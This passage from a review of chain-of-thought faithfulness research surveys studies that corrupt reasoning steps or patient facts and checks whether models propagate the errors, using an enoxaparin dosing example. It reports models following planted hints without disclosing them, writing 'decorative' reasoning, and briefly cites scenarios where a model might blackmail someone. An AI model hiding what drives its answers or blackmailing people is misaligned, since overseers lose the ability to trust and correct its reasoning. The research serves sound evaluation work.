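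Jiang and colleagues point out that a checklist can verify what a response states but not why the model stated it. To find out whether the model used the clearance of 25, a tester has to change that figure in the chain.

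## Corrupting a step to see what the model does next

Researchers have tested causal dependence by altering models' chains since at least 2023.

### Four early tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's chains of thought in four ways and recorded the effect on its answers.

| Test | What the tester does | Sign of a problem |
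|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the chain short and asks for the answer | The answer stays the same, so the missing steps may be decoration |
| Adding a mistake | Corrupts one sentence, has the model continue, then asks for the answer | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the chain | Accuracy falls, so the original wording may have carried hidden information |
| Filler | Replaces the chain with rows of dots | Accuracy rises, so the model may do useful work that its chain doesn't show |

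The study tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged four sentences, and how much the answers depended on them varied widely between question sets. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. Adding mistakes to the chains ranked the question sets in almost the same order.

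In one AQuA problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's chain of reasoning. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, even though the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. Its answer clearly depended on the altered sentence, but nobody could have predicted which wrong option it would pick.

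The paraphrasing and filler tests revealed no problem, since rewording the chains barely changed accuracy and rows of dots did not raise it. Researchers still use the filler test but sometimes score it differently. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. This makes the test an extreme form of early answering.

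Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without a chain. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models and found a flaw in the measure. A weak model that favours option A will often give the same answer with and without a chain, whatever the chain contains. They corrected for this by shuffling the options:

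$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{share of answers that match with and without a chain}}{\text{share of letters that match after shuffling the options}}$$

After this correction, models with higher accuracy had higher "unfaithfulness" scores. Accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation, up from 2.5% before the correction. The measure may therefore mostly show which questions a model can answer without writing out its reasoning. A model's ability to do this is not evidence that its chain is misleading, because the chain can still accurately give the reasons for the answer.

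### The current protocol

Later tests mostly develop the idea of adding a mistake. A typical one has eight steps:

1. Give the model a set of questions and keep the chains that lead to correct answers.
2. Split each chain into steps, for example at sentences or blank lines.
3. Choose a type of fault and a position in the chain.
4. Corrupt the step at that position.
5. Delete everything after it.
6. Make the model continue from there to a new answer.
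7. Repeat this several times, and do the same with the uncorrupted chain for comparison.
8. Classify each result as bypass (ignoring the error), correction (openly fixing it) or propagation (following it).

The model needs to continue its reasoning after the corrupted step because forcing an immediate answer can give a very different result. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) describes an experiment at 90 points in a small model's mathematical reasoning where the model would have answered correctly if stopped. At these points, the researchers inserted a sentence that said there was an earlier error and presented a wrong answer as correct. When the model had to answer immediately, with no chance to check the claim, only 32.2% of its answers were still correct and 64.4% matched the planted answer.

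Asking for the answer in a separate message causes the opposite problem, because the model can solve the question again from the beginning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* gives this as a reason to have the model continue the same text.

In the enoxaparin case, the correct chain of reasoning might have four steps: the patient is 80, weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 2.0; his clearance is 25 mL/min; the label recommends once-daily dosing when clearance is below 30 mL/min; so he should receive 60 mg once daily. A tester could corrupt this chain in several places.

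| Corrupted step | What contradicts it | Dose if the model follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine is 1.0 | The patient's record | 60 mg twice daily |
| Clearance is 50 | The figures in the step before | 60 mg twice daily |
| Once-daily dosing applies only below 15 | The drug label | 60 mg twice daily |
| Creatinine is 1.8 | The patient's record | 60 mg once daily |

The first two faults test whether the model compares a step with information in front of it. The false threshold tests whether it remembers the label, unless the tester has included the label in the prompt. The creatinine of 1.8 is useless as a test because it gives a clearance of 28, which is still below 30, so the dose would be the same whether the model followed the error or ignored it. Only a creatinine below about 1.67 would change the frequency.

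Some results fit none of the three categories. For example, if the model recommends 40 mg once daily after the change to 1.0, the answer is wrong but does not follow from the planted error. The tester should record such answers separately and use the uncorrupted chain to estimate how often the model makes ordinary mistakes.

The number of repetitions limits what the tester can conclude. If none of $n$ independent continuations follows the error, the highest propagation rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

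$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If the model never gives the double dose in eight continuations, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on how often it would do so is 31%. If it never does so in 300 continuations, the bound is about 1%. Eight runs of one case without a double dose are therefore weak evidence that the model would almost never give it.

### How often one model followed planted errors

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports a large test of this kind on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google. The researchers took 7,691 chains that had led to correct answers and corrupted a step about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. This produced 21,238 continuations that they could classify.

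The questions came from three sets: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The researchers altered numbers or operations in the GSM8K reasoning chains. In the other two sets, they introduced verbal errors, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one.

| Question set | Original accuracy | Bypass | Correction | Propagation |
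|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Gemma followed errors more often on the question sets it found harder. The same pattern appeared across MMLU subjects, which all used the same question format and fault types. The rate at which Gemma followed errors ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

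The comparison between GSM8K and the other sets has a weakness, because the sets differed in both difficulty and type of fault. The researchers therefore tried both types of fault on GSM8K and on a harder arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard.

| Propagation | GSM8K | Harder arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in a number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Fault in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation the model explained, and fault type for 0.8%. But fault type can matter more than this on a particular task. On the harder arithmetic, changing a number was more than three times as likely to produce a wrong answer as introducing an error in words. On logic and counting tasks, changing a number had slightly less effect than the verbal faults. A tester checking how a model reasons about dosing should therefore corrupt the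 figures used to calculate the dose.

The size of a numerical error made little difference. Adding one to a number and doubling it produced propagation rates within four percentage points of each other. The position of a fault mattered more, with propagation falling from 33.5% for early faults to 22.5% for late ones, partly because the model has more steps left in which to build on an early fault.

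The split between bypass and correction is much less reliable than the propagation rate. Simple rules classified some of the continuations, and another language model, Claude Haiku, classified the rest. When the researchers had the 15,336 continuations without propagation judged again under four sets of instructions, the share classified as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The propagation rate could not have changed in this test, because the new instructions applied only to continuations without propagation.

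Much of the disagreement between judges is about continuations that use the correct value without mentioning the error. Suppose the altered dosing step gives the creatinine as 1.0 and the model then writes "clearance is 25". One judge might count this as a correction because the model used the right figure, while another might call it a bypass because a reader would not learn of the error. Both descriptions are reasonable, so a published "correction rate" is hard to interpret without the judge's instructions.

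Two people also labelled 500 of the continuations without seeing the automatic labels. They always agreed on whether the model had propagated the error, and they classified many of the supposed corrections as bypasses. They found that the software had marked some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. In a random sample, they put propagation on that set at 24%, compared with 44% in the automatic labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%. The three sets stayed in the same order, but the 40.9% in the main results is probably too high.

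### Reasoning models usually recover

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found much less propagation. They tested nine open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic problems. They altered each chain at five positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and ran eight continuations each time.

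They used seven kinds of change. Two were harmless and either added a correct step written by another model or reworded the chain. Two added noise, either random characters or an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph. The other three were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the beginning of a chain about another subject.

In most settings, nearly every problem passed the main test, which required at least five correct answers out of eight. Larger models did better, and early changes hurt performance more. The strongest models stayed above 99% even after five successive wrong steps with some reasoning between them.

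The models often wrote phrases of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", just after a change. Sentences expressing doubt made up about 15% of ordinary chains. Their share rose sharply after noise or misleading text and returned to normal within about five sentences. In one example, after a planted passage about the American Civil War, a model wrote that its own problem was about a two-digit number and went back to solving it.

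Surprisingly, rewording the reasoning without adding errors reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change. The reworded chains had fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Rewording early in the chain also shortened several models' reasoning by about 60%. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. That is plausible, but the rewording also changed other aspects of style, and shorter reasoning could have reduced accuracy by itself.

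They also tested doubt more directly by adding the word "Wait" after each change in the logic problems. Adding it after a wrong step raised the share of problems that passed by less than one percentage point on average, while adding it after the start of an unrelated chain raised that share by up to 20.5 points. The models may already have been good at questioning wrong steps, leaving little room for improvement.

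Recovery made the reasoning longer. A wrong step made the chain 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models, while the unrelated Wikipedia text added at least 53% in every model. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after a wrong step, but it did the same after a correct step from another model, so the extra length was not specifically a response to errors. Longer reasoning delays the answer, and a hospital that measured only final accuracy would miss this.

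In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to GSM8K problems, with and without an error, using 100 problems for each type of error. Wrong arithmetic reduced accuracy the most, by 18 percentage points on average, but the effect varied greatly between models.

| Model | Accuracy after correct steps | Accuracy after an arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|
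| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, GPT-4o-mini received the false sum 42 + 14 = 54 and used 54 in the rest of its solution without questioning it. Gemini 3 Flash, given a different false sum, called it a typo and calculated the right figure. Mistral Large said it would check the partial solution for mistakes and reached the right answer, but never identified the error. Its response is another example of how hard it can be to distinguish bypass from correction.

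Changing the units in a solution reduced accuracy by about 9 points on average, and by 20 points for GPT-4o-mini. Unit errors are worrying in medicine, where a creatinine value can be in either of two units. But many of the problems did not specify the unit for the answer, so some responses marked wrong may have been reasonable.

False claims about what "the problem author thinks" did little harm overall, but one planted claim, that 40 + 5 = 4, led Ministral 8B to reinterpret a question about exercise and answer 60 instead of 45. The model did not use the false sum, so a tester who counted every wrong answer as propagation would misdescribe this one.

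### Why the rates differ

The choice of problems explains part of the difference between Gemma's results and those of the reasoning models. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine of their models had solved, including a weak 1.5-billion-parameter model. They could therefore attribute most later failures to the changes, but the problems were relatively easy for the stronger models. Gemma had to answer a question correctly only once for it to be included. Some of its correct answers on the harder sets may have been partly luck, and a small change could then lead to a wrong one.

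Training also affects how often a model follows a corrupted step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* repeats the test on Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, and on a small DeepSeek model trained for reasoning. On MMLU, propagation was 62.8% for Llama and 2.7% for DeepSeek. On BIG-Bench Hard, it was 65.5% and 16.8%. The DeepSeek model was less accurate than Gemma on all three question sets, yet it followed far fewer errors on these two. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers altered the explanation DeepSeek wrote after its main reasoning and had far fewer of its continuations to classify.

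Von Recum and colleagues found further evidence that the ability of the model continuing the chain matters. When the strong model QwQ-32B took over altered chains from the weakest model, 97.1% of problems passed. When the weakest model took over QwQ-32B's chains, 67.1% passed, barely more than the 65.3% that passed when it continued its own.

A model may also treat an error differently depending on who seems to have written it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from someone else, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. In *Fragile Thoughts*, the models received a partial solution to complete, so they may have treated it as another person's work. The tests on Gemma and the nine reasoning models placed the error in the model's own chain.

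According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding "Wait" reduces the blind spot by 89.3%. Von Recum and colleagues found a much smaller effect after wrong steps, probably because the reasoning models they tested often wrote "wait" without help.

These differences make it risky to apply a published propagation rate to a hospital's own system. The rate could change substantially with a different model, different training, easier or harder cases, or a change in how the error appears.

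### What an unchanged answer means

Suppose the tester changes the creatinine to 1.0 and the model still recommends 60 mg once daily. The model may have ignored the chain and used an answer it had already reached. It may have detected the error and corrected for it without mentioning it. Or it may have reread the record and solved the case from the start. The text can look the same in all three situations.

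Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. They placed an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning. In 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases, three DeepSeek reasoning models carried the error through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the correct answer. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases.

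The models might have recovered because they had seen GSM8K's published answers during training, so Phan and colleagues wrote new problems. The models still recovered. They might also have ignored the chain and solved the question again, so the researchers hid the question while the models wrote their final answers, and the same pattern appeared.

They conclude that the models detect errors internally. This is possible, but hiding the question does not completely rule out that the models solved the problem again. A chain that contains "3 + 4 = 6" still provides both numbers, so a model could add them again without having recognized the mistake. In the dosing case, a chain with the right age, weight and creatinine but a clearance of 50 would also contain everything needed to recalculate the clearance.

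Propagation is easier to interpret. If the corrupted step leads the model to recommend twice-daily dosing, and the uncorrupted chain almost never does, the answer depended on that step. This is also a dangerous failure, because the record given to the model still showed the correct creatinine. The same result would therefore count in the model's favour in a test of causal dependence but against it in a safety test.

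The tester therefore has to decide what to measure before running the test.

| Property tested | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal dependence | The answer changes as the altered step implies | The answer stays the same |
| Resistance to errors | The answer is still correct | The model follows the error |
| Open correction | The model identifies the error and answers correctly | The model follows the error or recovers silently |

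Without that decision, a developer could describe any result as good news, calling the reasoning "faithful" if the propagation rate is high and the model "robust" if it is low.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, use a scoring rule that shows how much the choice matters. Their benchmark has 7,186 items from seven areas, including law, mathematics and computer code. For each item, they put a complete but flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning. To pass, the model must meet three conditions:

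- Its original reasoning and answer are consistent with each other.
- Its output after the flawed argument is also consistent. If the model abandons the argument, it must point out what was wrong with it.
- The flawed argument changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer.

Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of outputs failed. The most common reason was inconsistency after the flawed argument, for example when a model dropped it without explanation. A model can therefore pass by following the bad argument to a wrong answer, but fails if it silently returns to the correct one. If the third condition is taken literally, a model also fails when it openly rejects the argument and returns to its original conclusion. The score is a poor measure of safety, and Han and colleagues present it as a measure of faithfulness, separate from accuracy.

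This scoring rule also helps explain why reasoning models can look good in one study and bad in another. Han and colleagues compared versions of two model families before and after training that mainly rewards correct final answers. The average pass rate fell from 60.1% to 46.3% in one family and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. Such training encourages a model to recover from errors but not to explain how it did so, which could improve results in von Recum and colleagues' test while lowering the score in *RFEval*.

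### Edits with one correct effect

The result of altering a step is easier to interpret when it is clear how the answer should change. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into a final answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry student's work by marking each item on a checklist as true or false, and the marks and the items' weights determine the grade. If the tester changes one mark, only one new grade is correct.

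Let $m$ be the model's checklist, $y$ its answer and $C$ the rule. The tester replaces the checklist with an edited version $m^*$, and the model gives a new answer $y^*$. Somov and colleagues calculate two scores:

$$F_{\text{before}} = \text{share of cases where } C(m) = y$$

$$F_{\text{both}} = \text{share of cases where } C(m) = y \text{ and } C(m^*) = y^*$$

A model can have a high first score without using its checklist, because it may reach the same answer directly from the question. The second score also requires the model's answer to change correctly after the edit. The researchers tested 12 models on four tasks, with the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen models turned off. On three of the tasks, the second score averaged 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the first, and some individual gaps were much larger.

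| Task and model | Consistent before the edit | Consistent before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry, Llama-3.1 70B | 70% | 64% |
| Checking a factual claim, Qwen-3 32B | 85% | 50% |
| Predicting a program's output, Qwen-3 235B | 74% | 16% |

The largest model did worst on the programming task, probably because it could work out the output from the code without using the edited steps. Models also tended to follow edits that introduced errors more often than edits that fixed them. A pharmacist who corrects the creatinine in a model's worksheet may therefore find that the dose doesn't change as expected.

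A model may fail to follow an edit because it made a mistake applying the rule, not because it ignored the edit. Somov and colleagues therefore had the model pass its checklist to a program that applied the rule. The gap between the two scores fell below three percentage points in most cases. Stronger instructions to trust the edited steps had mixed effects. For Qwen-3 8B, they raised the second score from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% on factual claims.

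The dosing case suits this method well. The tester can change the creatinine value in a worksheet, then use the Cockcroft–Gault equation and the drug label to calculate the only dose that follows. If the model's answer changes to exactly this dose, that is good evidence that it used the edited value. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have rejected the value because it contradicts the patient's record. To remove that conflict, the tester has to either tell the model that the worksheet takes precedence or leave the creatinine out of the rest of the prompt.

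Having a program calculate the dose from the worksheet would ensure that the dose depends on the worksheet, but a creatinine miscopied as 1.0 would still double the dose. Like the rule-based checks of single steps, this method works only for decisions that follow a fixed rule.

### Planted errors and the errors models make

One objection to almost all of these tests is that models rarely write the errors that testers plant, so their responses may reveal little about how they handle their own mistakes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* acknowledges that no model would spontaneously write some of its planted sentences, such as a sudden claim that the answer is "clearly" the Golgi apparatus.

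The results of Phan and colleagues support this objection. The models that recovered from many planted errors rarely recovered from errors in their own reasoning. At most 1.9% of ordinary cases had a wrong chain followed by a right answer. That figure understates recovery somewhat, because most ordinary chains contained no error to recover from. Among the GSM8K chains that reached a wrong conclusion, the models gave the right answer about 5% to 11% of the time, still far below the rate for planted errors. However, the models' own errors probably occurred on harder problems, so the origin of the error may not explain the whole difference.

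*Thought Branches* (2025) compares artificial and natural changes more directly, using scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. When the researchers replaced a sentence in the model's reasoning with a handwritten one, or with one from another context, the model's behaviour hardly changed. The handwritten sentences often fitted the surrounding text badly, and the model ignored them or soon reversed them. When the model itself generated alternative sentences at the same point, some of them reduced the rate of blackmail or reporting by as much as 100%.

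A low propagation rate from clumsy edits may therefore overstate a model's resistance to its own errors. Edits can also understate that resistance, because a planted sentence that confidently states a wrong answer may influence the model more than the small misreadings it would normally make.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* offers two replies. First, the planted text did influence the model, since its distinctive words reappeared more often in continuations that ended in wrong answers than in those that ignored the error. Second, some deployed systems receive wrong steps they did not write, for example from a retrieved document, a faulty tool or a person who edits the reasoning. For those uses, a planted error is a fairly realistic test.

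Testers can study a model's own errors by starting from reasoning chains that failed without interference. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) does this with a small Qwen model's failed attempts at competition mathematics. The researchers cut each attempt at ten points and ran 16 continuations from each cut, without adding any text. In the examples they show, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply at a later point and stayed low, which suggests that the attempt became hard to rescue there.

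For the enoxaparin case, a tester could run the model on many similar patients, collect reasoning chains in which it misread a creatinine value on its own, and cut each chain off just after the mistake. This would take far more work than planting the error, because a good model might misread very few values and someone would have to find those mistakes. A practical compromise is to collect a small set of natural errors and check whether the model follows them about as often as it follows planted ones.

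## How medical models respond when steps or patient facts are changed

Researchers can test a medical model by changing either its reasoning steps or the description of the patient. If they change only the steps, the model can still solve the case again from the patient's details. Changing the description replaces the original fact, but the new fact can influence the answer without passing through the steps. Testers therefore need both kinds of edit.

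Most edits to patient facts are small changes of wording. For the 80-year-old with the blood clot, they might look like this:

| Edit | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | "Severe kidney impairment" becomes "mild" | Points out the conflict with a creatinine of 2.0 |
| Negation | "Reports black stools" becomes "does not report black stools" | Stops treating the stools as a sign of bleeding |
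| Age | 80 becomes 50 | Clearance 37.5 mL/min, so 60 mg twice daily |
| Sex | "Man" becomes "woman" | Clearance 21 mL/min, so still 60 mg once daily |
| Removed finding | The creatinine result disappears | Asks for the result |

Changing the patient's sex from male to female lowers the clearance from 25 to 21, because the Cockcroft–Gault formula multiplies the result by 0.85 for women, but the dose stays the same. A model that still calculates 25 gives the right dose even though its calculation does not account for the change, so the tester has to read the chain of reasoning as well as the answer.

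### An audit of 14 models

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed both reasoning steps and patient facts. They used 200 questions from each of four sets of medical questions with fixed answer options: MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU. They tested 14 models: nine open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (four of them specialized in medicine), two open reasoning models with 8 billion parameters, and the commercial models GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected about 364,000 responses, including some from extra tests on non-medical questions.

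A program made the edits using 30 rules. Seventeen altered the reasoning chain by cutting it short, deleting a step, changing a number, inserting an irrelevant note, swapping steps or rewording it. The other 13 altered the question by removing a sentence, changing the patient's age or sex, negating a finding, replacing a severity word with its opposite, adding an irrelevant sentence or changing a time phrase.

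One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the program changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B wrote a new chain of reasoning that still discussed acute mountain sickness, and it chose the same drug as before.

Xu and colleagues call this pattern decoupling. Their main measure, the chain-decoupling rate, covers edits to age, sex, negation and severity:

$$\text{chain-decoupling rate} = \frac{\text{edits after which the chain omits the new fact and the answer stays the same}}{\text{all such edits}}$$

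The rate was 72.9% across 10,615 edits. This figure covers only the 11 open models, because the researchers did not store the commercial models' reasoning chains.

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Nine of the 11 models had rates between 68% and 96%. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill had a lower rate, 50.9%, but mainly because its answer often changed when its chain didn't mention the new fact. Across all 11 models, only about 15% of the changed answers came with a chain that mentioned the new fact, so a clinician who read the other chains would not have learned what had changed.

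Editing the chain had little effect on accuracy. The median change across all 14 models was about zero, and 11 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. Writing a chain also didn't help the nine open models that were not trained for reasoning. Their median accuracy was 0.4 points lower with a chain than when they answered directly.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the chains are largely "decorative", meaning that the final answers do not causally depend on them. They say their tests do not show that the chains are "unfaithful", which would also require the chains to misdescribe whatever did produce the answers. A decorative chain can still help a reader check the answer.

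### How well the evidence supports "decorative"

An unchanged answer was often the right response to these edits. Two clinicians from an anaesthesiology department reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither said that the correct answer had clearly changed. That figure includes questions they found ambiguous, and they agreed that the answer had not changed for only 60.4%. In about a quarter of the sample, the edit added an irrelevant sentence, which should not change the answer.

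Xu and colleagues anticipated this problem, so their measure includes the chain. They argue that a faithful chain should include a changed fact even if the answer stays the same. That is reasonable for the mountain sickness question, where the chain was about the wrong illness, but less convincing when the new fact is irrelevant. For example, a good explanation of how to treat a sprained ankle need not include the patient's sex. The decoupling rate does not distinguish chains that repeat the old fact from chains that sensibly leave the subject out.

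How they detected mentions seems to matter less. Their rule looked for the new word and could miss a paraphrase, so they had a language model judge whether each chain used the new fact. The rate barely changed, at 74.3%. But this judge would also count a chain as decoupled for ignoring an irrelevant fact.

Some of the edited questions made little medical sense. One clinician considered 54.8% of the edits valid and the other 36.5%. The program changes the age of anyone over 60 to 8, 14 or 17, which would turn the man with the clot into a child or teenager without changing the rest of his record. A model that ignored such an edit might be treating it as a mistake.

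The evidence from altered reasoning chains has different weaknesses. One is that accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong.

| Model | Answers changed after cutting the chain short | After deleting a step | After inserting an irrelevant note | Change in accuracy over five kinds of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 22% | 15% | +1.7 points |
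| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 16% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 5% | 1% | −1.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 6% | 3% | −0.7 |

Mistral's answers were clearly sensitive to its reasoning chain, but not always appropriately, since even an irrelevant note changed 15% of them. "Decorative" better describes the reasoning of Gemma and the larger Qwen model, because few of their answers changed.

The edits were also mild. They introduced a false medical claim only when a changed number happened to create one. The program adds −3, −1, 1, 2 or 7 to a randomly chosen number in the chain, possibly the "1" in "Step 1". If it changed the creatinine of 2.0 in the enoxaparin chain, the result would be −1.0, 1.0, 3.0, 4.0 or 9.0, and only 1.0 would plausibly lead to the wrong dose. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these models would respond to a believable error in a step that determines the dose.

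The models could also have solved the intact question again, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Memorization is another possible explanation, although Xu and colleagues say that editing the chain instead of the question rules it out. A model that has memorized the answer to a public exam question can give that answer regardless of what its chain contains.

The paper's main reply is that three separate tests agree: the reasoning chains rarely mention the edits, altering the chains doesn't reduce accuracy, and neither does leaving them out. But the third test is weak evidence that chains have no effect on answers, because two models were much less accurate when they wrote one. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points lower with a chain than when it answered directly, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.7 points lower.

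Wu and colleagues found a similar loss in a much larger comparison on real clinical text. Of the 95 models, 82 scored lower on average when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. Weaker models lost the most, but GPT-4o also lost 3.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6. The loss was larger on items where the model wrote out longer reasoning. This suggests that reasoning often harms performance on these tasks, which is a different problem from reasoning that doesn't influence the answer.

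The models did respond to some changes in the case. Removing one sentence from the question changed 33% to 72% of answers, depending on the model. The decoupling rate does not include this edit.

| Edit to the question | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B | Med42-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a sentence | 33% | 34% | 42% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 17% | 19% | 26% |
| Negate a finding | 16% | 17% | 28% |
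| Change age or sex | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| Reverse severity | 11% | 11% | 12% |

Removing a sentence had roughly twice the effect of adding an irrelevant one, such as a remark that the patient drinks three cups of coffee a day, so the models were using some of the patient's details. But adding the irrelevant sentence changed more answers than reversing the severity did. This second comparison is imperfect because only about 14% of the questions contained a severity word to reverse, while an extra sentence can be added to almost any question.

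The two clinicians reviewed 75 answers that changed after an edit and agreed that 10 of them, or 13.3%, could have harmed a patient. Individually, one judged 13 harmful and the other 25. In one case, a model changed its answer to non-urgent for a patient with signs resembling sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The researchers' automatic check for dangerous changes, which searches the answers for words such as "stroke" and "sepsis", flagged only two of the 75. Nearly half of the 75 answers came from the two small reasoning models, so 13.3% is not an estimate of how often a typical medical model would do harm.

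Xu and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B to choose only an answer that followed from their written reasoning. This made almost no difference to the sensitivity measures, so the finding is probably not due to one badly worded prompt, at least for these two models.

The audit is good evidence that small medical and general models often write reasoning chains that don't reflect changes to the patient's details, but weaker evidence that their answers don't depend on those chains. It provides little evidence about large reasoning models, since the only reasoning models in it have 8 billion parameters.

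### Removing the facts that a model cites

Afolabi and colleagues tested the larger commercial models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 100 MedQA questions, they asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with "REDACTED" and ran the model again. About 10% to 12% of these replacements changed the answer.

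This test is described as removing steps from the reasoning chain, but it edits the patient's description, and the model writes a completely new response each time. The test therefore shows whether the answer depended on a fact the model cited, but not whether it depended on the written step.

One of their examples shows why the figure is so low. A baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair, pale skin and an unusual finding in his white blood cells. The researchers removed "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned hospital stays for bacterial infections. The other clues pointed to the same rare disease, so a doctor would probably give the same diagnosis without the removed words. Exam questions often contain several clues to one answer, so removing them one at a time will make each look unnecessary.

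Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and take this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. The comparison is misleading because they calculated the harm rate from questions the model had answered correctly and the improvement rate from the few it had got wrong.

| Model | Correct before removal | Removals that spoiled a correct answer | Removals that fixed a wrong answer | Average accuracy after removal |
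|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 of 100 | 5% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 of 100 | 11% | 14% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 of 100 | 9% | 22% | 84% |

Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 originally answered 92 correctly and 8 incorrectly. Removing the cited facts made 5% of the correct answers wrong (about 4.6) and 31% of the wrong answers right (about 2.5), so accuracy fell by about two points. It fell for the other models too.

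The same study tested whether the models favour an answer because of its position. The researchers showed each model three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B, followed by a question with a different correct answer. The models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned position, but position had hardly any influence on the answers.

Hints had a much larger effect. The researchers added a line to each question naming one option as correct. When that option was wrong, GPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. GPT-5 and Gemini never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did in 51 of 100 cases. Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it. The prompt asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, so the explanations were not the models' full chains of reasoning.

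The researchers also asked five doctors and ten laypeople to rate the models' replies to 30 medical questions from a public internet forum. On a scale of 1 to 5, the doctors gave GPT-5 an average of 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. The laypeople's ratings for trustworthiness were much closer together, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83. For GPT-5, the doctors' accuracy ratings and the laypeople's trust ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Like other human ratings, these measure the quality of the replies rather than their faithfulness.

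One hundred questions are enough to establish that a wrong hint has a large effect. They also support the finding that most single removals leave the answer unchanged, since the 95% confidence intervals for how often a removal changes the answer run from 6% to 17% across the three models. But the sample is too small to rank the models on how often they follow hints, and the rate of improved answers is based on only 8 to 14 questions per model. A larger sample would not fix the problem of repeated clues, so researchers would need to remove several related facts at once or write cases in which one fact decides the answer.

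### Chest X-rays and faults in clinical reasoning

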